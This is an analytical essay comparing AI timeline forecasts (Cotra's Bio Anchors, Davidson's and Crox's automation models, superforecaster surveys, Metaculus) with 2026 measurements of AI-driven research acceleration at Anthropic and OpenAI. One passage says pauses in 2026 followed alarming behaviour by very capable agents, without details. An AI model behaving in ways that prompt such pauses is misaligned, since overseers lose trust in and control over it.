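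The same calculation works for slow adoption. Each row of the table shows the probability of reaching a milestone by the end of 2035, based on how much earlier or later it comes than full automation in the simulation without delays.

| Timing of the milestone | Higher requirements | Lower requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Two years earlier | 32% | 58% |
| Same time | 26% | 52% |
| Two years later | 20% | 45% |
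| Five years later | 11% | 27% |

The top row shows the economy growing at Cotra's rate with no lag in adoption. If adoption takes four years and nobody slows development, the economy reaches that rate two years after full automation becomes possible, as in the third row. The bottom row adds a deliberate three-year delay. The figures are rough because they apply the same lag to every simulated history and rely on median growth rates.

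A pause in training may delay AGI by less than the length of the pause. Suppose developers stop training larger models and improving algorithms for two years, but the compute they could put into a single run keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. When they resume, they can immediately start a much larger run, so they have lost only two years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms would otherwise have improved three-fold a year, this loss sets them back about eleven months. The delay would be longer if investors lost interest during the pause and stopped paying for new chips.

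The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. A two-year delay changes the outcome for 2035 only in scenarios where the milestone would otherwise have arrived in 2034 or 2035. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 could be certain of such a delay and still expect AGI well before 2035. The pauses of 2026 followed alarming behaviour by very capable agents, which suggests that slowdowns are most likely when AI is advancing quickly. In that case, many two-year delays would occur in scenarios where the milestone would otherwise have arrived a few years before 2035, and they would lower the probability by 2035 less than the formula gives for the same overall q. A delay of five years or more would move many of those early arrivals past 2035.

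## How the forecasts compare with events and with human forecasters

By late 2026, readers can check the models' inputs against measurements, and a few predictions for specific dates against what AI companies report, though it is too early to score forecasts for 2035. Readers can also compare the models' forecasts with answers to similar questions from forecasters who did not help build the models.

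### Alexander's verdict on Bio Anchors

In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of her premises right but that her forecast date was about twenty years too late. She assumed that AI would improve mainly through more computation, with better algorithms acting as a multiplier on it, and that progress would be smooth enough to extrapolate. He thinks these assumptions have mostly proved correct and that her projections of spending and chip prices were close. He attributes the error to her assumption that algorithms would improve more slowly than they did.

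Alexander uses measured rates of 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale the two contribute almost equally to growth in effective compute.

Progress has also been less smooth than he suggests. He counts only two breaks in the history of AI, one in the growth of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the second break on three of the four capability measures it tested, not only on time horizons. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace since October 2025, which would be a third break. Forecasters can extend the new trend after such a break, but the break is hard to predict from the old trend.

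Alexander writes that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to present opinion. A rough calculation supports this. At Cotra's 2020 prices, the $1 billion training run she expected in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year from 2020, they would be 243 times as efficient by 2025, and the run would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If spending then doubled and prices halved every 2.5 years, as she assumed, effective compute would grow about 5.2-fold a year. It would reach 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, near the middle of her distribution, in 2032, whereas her model's median was 2052. This calculation ignores her limits on how far algorithms could improve.

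The 2026 correction came too late for anyone who planned around the 2052 median. With a better growth rate, the formula does give a date that many people now find plausible. But because AGI has not arrived, Alexander can compare the corrected date only with current opinion, which comes partly from related models. He also knew which input had been wrong before he corrected it.

A stricter test of the corrected model is to check its predictions other than the date. Even with 3-fold algorithmic progress, the automation curve in Davidson's version implies that AI in 2026 can do much less AI research than it apparently can.

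Alexander gives partial credit to Yudkowsky, who had argued that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method first, so AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought either way. No such method has appeared, but forecasts have moved in the direction Yudkowsky expected. Alexander is harder on critics who took the model's flaws as a reason to expect nothing unusual, since an unreliable estimate can be too late as easily as too early.

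### Crox's scenarios for 2025 and 2026

Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model is easier to test because it gives the share of AI research that AI can do by particular years. In the central scenario, AI can do about 10% by the end of 2025, over 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. In the aggressive scenario, it can do more than a third by the end of 2025 and all of it by the end of 2026. In the conservative scenario, AI doesn't start to speed up research significantly until the early 2030s.

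The aggressive scenario has almost certainly not come true. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research rather than making fully autonomous contributions.

Judging the other two scenarios requires knowing what share of research AI could take over. The companies publish several figures that appear to measure this.

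#### What the laboratories count

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above, with 26% at AL4 and none at AL5. The AL4 share had been under 1% in February.

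AL4 does not mean the same as automation in Davidson's model, which Crox updated. If it did, Crox's central scenario would have been far too high for the end of 2025 and too low for 2026. Davidson's model counts the tasks people did in 2020, weighted by what they earned from them. Anthropic's index covers the work its people and AI systems do now, and AI changes that mix. Suppose that writing tests used to make up 10 of every 100 units of research work, and that AI takes it over and does six times as much because it costs little. AI then does 60 of 150 units, or 40% of current work, but has automated only 10% of the original tasks.

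The index can also understate what AI could do, because it records what AI does now, while Davidson's share includes anything AI could profitably take over within a year. But a person still supervises work at AL4, and Davidson would count that supervision as a task AI hasn't automated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

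OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition specifies how difficult the tasks are but not what share of tasks the system must be able to do. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

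OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Counts of hours can also overstate how long agents are active. By August, agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, but agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes this waiting, the agents were active for only 1.2 times as many hours as the employees worked.

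#### Working back from the speed-up

The pace of progress gives an indirect estimate of the share. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

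In Davidson's task formula, the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI corresponds to automating between 16% and 41% of tasks. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives about 6% to 60%. Crox's figure of over 20% is well within the METR-based range, but half or double that figure would be too.

The estimate of the acceleration may be too high. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Staff reports are even less reliable. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026)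 had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic judged in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is consistent with a speed-up of 1.7 times. The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

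If METR is roughly right, Crox's central scenario may be about right on the share of AI research that is automated but underestimate how much this speeds up progress. He expected partial automation to barely change the pace of AI progress in 2026 and 2027, with rapid acceleration beginning only in 2028, once AI could do more than 80% of the research. But the pace at Anthropic had nearly doubled by October 2026. His conservative scenario looks less accurate still, because AI already appears to be doing what it did not expect until the 2030s. That scenario could be right only if most of the measured acceleration comes from the choice of benchmarks or from causes other than automation.

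Outsiders can do little to settle this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and notes that nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

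### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Most of the people who build these models belong to a small community that already takes early AGI seriously. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gives a view from outside that community. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers to three questions about computing into Bio Anchors.

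| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on it then doubles in | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves in | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves in | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that training is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
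| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |

Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar includes the upward correction she made in 2022. Using the superforecasters' numbers moves the median date for transformative AI to about 2090. A straight line between their figures for 2030 and 2050 gives a probability of about 7% by 2035.

Spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input, and it is the input the superforecasters most clearly got wrong. Their answers imply that the largest training run would cost about $300 million in 2050, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million. Hadshar noted in 2023 that the largest run had already cost more than they expected by the end of 2024. Many of them had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra asked how much a rich company could afford and worked backwards. In 2022 she became less confident of a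 $1 billion run by 2025 because technology shares had fallen.

The superforecasters' estimate of algorithmic progress was closer to the measured rate than Cotra's. The comparison slightly favors them because their question was about image recognition, where Cotra also expected faster progress than on a transformative model. Their combined inputs imply that effective compute grows about 2-fold a year, while the measured growth is 11- or 12-fold.

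#### Why 35% became 3.75%

With the superforecasters' inputs, Bio Anchors gives about a 35% chance that training transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. When the institute asked them directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%. Accepting both numbers means giving only about a one-in-nine chance of a transformed economy by 2070, even if developers can afford the training run by then.

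The milestones explain part of this. The institute defined transformative AI as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% within a year, which requires people to use the AI. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. The probability falls by a factor of 2.7 from affordability to AGI, and by a further factor of 3.5 from AGI to rapid growth. Many of the superforecasters evidently thought that regulation, slow adoption or physical limits could hold growth below 15% even after AGI. The 15% threshold is lower than the 20–30% a year in Cotra's definition, so a stricter definition of growth can't be the reason.

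The forecasters had not endorsed the rest of the model either. Nobody asked them how much compute transformative AI would need, and Hadshar thinks they probably would not have accepted Cotra's distribution. A forecaster can predict chip prices carefully and still put the probability of transformative AI near zero, if they doubt that any amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods.

Their direct answers are also inconsistent. The median probability of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though any growth that met the earlier deadline would also meet the later one. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least one half, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. The experts were even less consistent about growth, with 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Hurried answers to a survey at the end of a long tournament could explain discrepancies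 of this size, but probably not the whole ninefold gap.

The low number therefore seems to reflect scepticism about the model and about explosive growth. The spending forecast has proved wrong, but events haven't tested the claim that very capable AI would leave growth below 15%.

### Experts and crowds in 2026

More recent forecasts give considerably earlier dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, somewhat below the Bio Anchors estimate from 2020.

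The institute's milestone is much harder to reach than Cotra's, however. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one can delay the date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, which is open to anyone, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Those questions depend on whether a system passes specified tests and don't require any change in the economy.

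| Forecast | Milestone | Probability by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' own median, 2022 | World output grows 15% in a year | below 4% |
| Superforecasters' inputs in Bio Anchors, 2022 | A developer can afford the training run | about 7%, interpolated |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | about 15%, interpolated |
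| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | over 50% |

The 15% is only a rough guide because it assumes that the experts' probability rises in a straight line from zero in 2026 to 40% in 2050. It is well below the figures from Davidson's simulation, even though his milestone is at least as hard to reach.

The expert panel may be making the same mistake as the superforecasters of 2022, who predicted only modest changes from current values for a quantity that was growing several-fold a year. The institute itself said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters outside the companies also can't see unreleased models, and METR needed those models to detect the full acceleration at Anthropic.

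The modellers' weakness is that they build their models around computation, because they can measure it, and leave out or guess at the data, institutions and physical work that an economist or a hospital manager would think of first. The panel's wider experience is more useful for judging those factors, especially in forecasts of economic growth. The modellers' earlier dates deserve more weight for the automation of AI research, where there are fewer such obstacles and the recent evidence is strongest.
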